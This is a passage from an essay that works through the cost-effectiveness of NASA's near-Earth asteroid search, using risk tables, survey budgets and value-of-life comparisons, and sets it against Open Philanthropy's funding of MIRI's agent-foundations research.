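The search for near-Earth asteroids has a much better record of results. In 1998 NASA set out to find, within ten years, 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least one kilometre across. An impact by one of these could damage the global climate. NASA passed 90% around 2011, and astronomers have now found about 95%.

Astronomers can estimate how many asteroids remain undiscovered by checking how often their telescopes see ones they already know. If 95% of the large asteroids a survey sees are already in the catalogue, the catalogue probably contains about 95% of all large asteroids. The true figure may be a little lower, because the missing asteroids tend to have orbits that make them hard to see.

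Searching for asteroids lowers the estimated risk because nearly all of them turn out to be on safe paths, and because early warning would allow time to deflect any that weren't. NASA successfully tested deflection in 2022, when its DART spacecraft hit a small asteroid, Dimorphos, and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated a one in 6,000 chance that an asteroid between one and ten kilometres across will hit Earth in an average century. For the next century, his estimate was one in 120,000, because astronomers had found about 95% of the estimated 920 asteroids of this size and none of those was a threat. The search had therefore lowered the estimated chance of an impact by about 158 in a million. The reduction in existential risk is smaller, since an asteroid at the lower end of that size range would probably not cause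 extinction.

If all 920 asteroids were equally dangerous, each discovery would lower the risk by about 0.18 millionths. Each further year of searching would still be worth less than the last, because the same telescopes would find fewer asteroids. The next table is based on Ord's starting risk and, for illustration, a discovery rate of a fifth of the remaining asteroids each year.

| Share already found | Impact risk from the rest (millionths per century) | Removed by one more year of searching |
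| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 167 | 33 |
| 50% | 83 | 17 |
| 90% | 17 | 3.3 |
| 95% | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| 99% | 1.7 | 0.3 |

NASA was spending about $4 million a year on the search around 2010. At that rate of spending, removing a millionth of impact risk would cost about $120,000 at the start of the search and $2.4 million once 95% of the asteroids were in the catalogue. The real cost probably rose more steeply, because surveys tend to find the largest and most dangerous asteroids first.

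### Choosing the next search

With fewer large asteroids left to find, NASA had to decide whether to look for smaller ones. It appointed a science definition team, which published *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects to Smaller Limiting Diameters* in 2003. The team estimated how many asteroids there were of each size, how often they would hit, and how much harm they would do through land impacts, tsunamis and effects on the climate. It then simulated how quickly different telescopes would find them.

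The candidates included ground-based telescopes with mirrors from one to eight metres across, and space telescopes from half a metre to two metres, some near Earth and others as far away as the orbit of Venus. The team compared the cost of each system with the deaths and damage it was expected to prevent.

The team recommended finding 90% of the potentially hazardous asteroids at least 140 metres across, which would remove about 90% of the remaining risk from asteroids smaller than a kilometre. Several systems could do this in 7 to 20 years, for between $236 million and $397 million, or $2.6 million to $4.4 million for each percentage point of that risk removed. It concluded that the benefits greatly exceeded the costs.

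In 2005 Congress gave NASA until 2020 to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across, but it didn't provide enough money. *Defending Planet Earth*, a 2010 report by a committee of the US National Research Council, concluded that NASA could not meet the deadline. It also described what three possible annual budgets would buy.

| Annual budget | What it would buy |
| --- | --- |
| $10 million | The existing surveys and some radar observations, but never the 90% goal |
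| $50 million | A suitable ground-based telescope programme, reaching the goal by about 2030 |
| $250 million | Telescopes on the ground and in space, a faster and more reliable survey, and a test of deflection |

A funder can learn more from this table than from a single recommended budget. It shows a threshold between $10 million and $50 million, below which the telescopes are too small to see most of the faint asteroids, however long they search. Above the threshold, more money mainly speeds up the search and protects against failure. Spending $50 million a year for 20 years would come to $1 billion.

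NASA's annual budget for the work grew to about $40 million by 2014. By 2025 astronomers had found a little under half of the estimated 25,000 near-Earth asteroids of at least 140 metres. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory, which began observing that year, should find many more. NASA is also building an infrared space telescope, NEO Surveyor, and as of 2025 planned to launch it in September 2027 at the earliest. NASA expects the telescope to find about two thirds of the asteroids of this size within five years, and expects to reach the 90% goal several years after that.

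NASA has committed about $1.2 billion to NEO Surveyor. Before adjusting for inflation, that is three to five times what the 2003 team expected a whole search to cost. The team's engineers could simulate how the returns would change with the size of the search, but they still underestimated its cost.

### When the benefit is no longer existential

A 140-metre asteroid could destroy a city or a region but not humanity, so the new search has to be worth its cost mainly for the deaths it would prevent in disasters short of extinction. The 2010 committee estimated that asteroids kill an average of 91 people a year. In almost every year the number is zero, and the average reflects very rare disasters that would kill many people.

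Preventing all of those deaths for a century would save 9,100 lives. At $5,000 a life, the cost of saving one with bed nets in Thorstad's example, that would be worth about $45 million, far less than NEO Surveyor costs. At $5 million a life, closer to what rich governments spend on safety at home, it would be worth about $45 billion. People who accept every figure in both studies could still disagree about whether to build the telescope if they compare it with different uses of the money.

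### The two cases side by side

| | HRAD | Asteroid search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of the risk | Expert opinions that differ enormously | Impact rates from craters and counts of asteroids |
| Returns curve | Unknown, and possibly all or nothing | Simulated in advance, then checked against discoveries |
| Feedback | A few reviews, years apart | New discoveries every month |
| Supply | A small number of unusual researchers | Mainly a matter of telescopes, which money can buy |

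The asteroid search can also succeed in part. A half-complete catalogue removes about half of the risk it was meant to remove, whereas a half-finished theory of reliable reasoning might remove none. This made it much safer for NASA to start with a small budget, since it could measure what the first few years had achieved and work out what was left.

NASA was slow to act on feedback. It knew by 2010 that its budget was too small to reach the goal, and it will miss the original deadline by well over a decade. MIRI's leaders had much worse information but changed direction within a year of deciding that their main project was failing. A funder needs both a measure of progress and somebody willing to change the budget in response to it.

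For asteroids, people could use data to estimate the baseline risk, the returns curve, the marginal value of another telescope and most of the costs. They relied on judgement when they chose a value for a life, a deadline and a cut-off of 140 metres, and when they assumed that a warning would lead to a successful deflection. For HRAD, the funder had data on salaries, staff numbers and hiring, and structured opinions about five results. It had to judge the chance that the theory would help, the shape of the returns curve and what the researchers would otherwise have done.

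Open Philanthropy could have improved that last input most easily. In 2016 it guessed that MIRI generally wasn't drawing researchers away from places where they would do more good, such as the top AI laboratories. Several MIRI researchers left when their projects ended after 2020, and the Agent Foundations team followed in 2024. Asking all of them what they did next, and what they had turned down to join MIRI, would take very little effort and would replace a guess about the calculation's most important number with a few dozen real cases.
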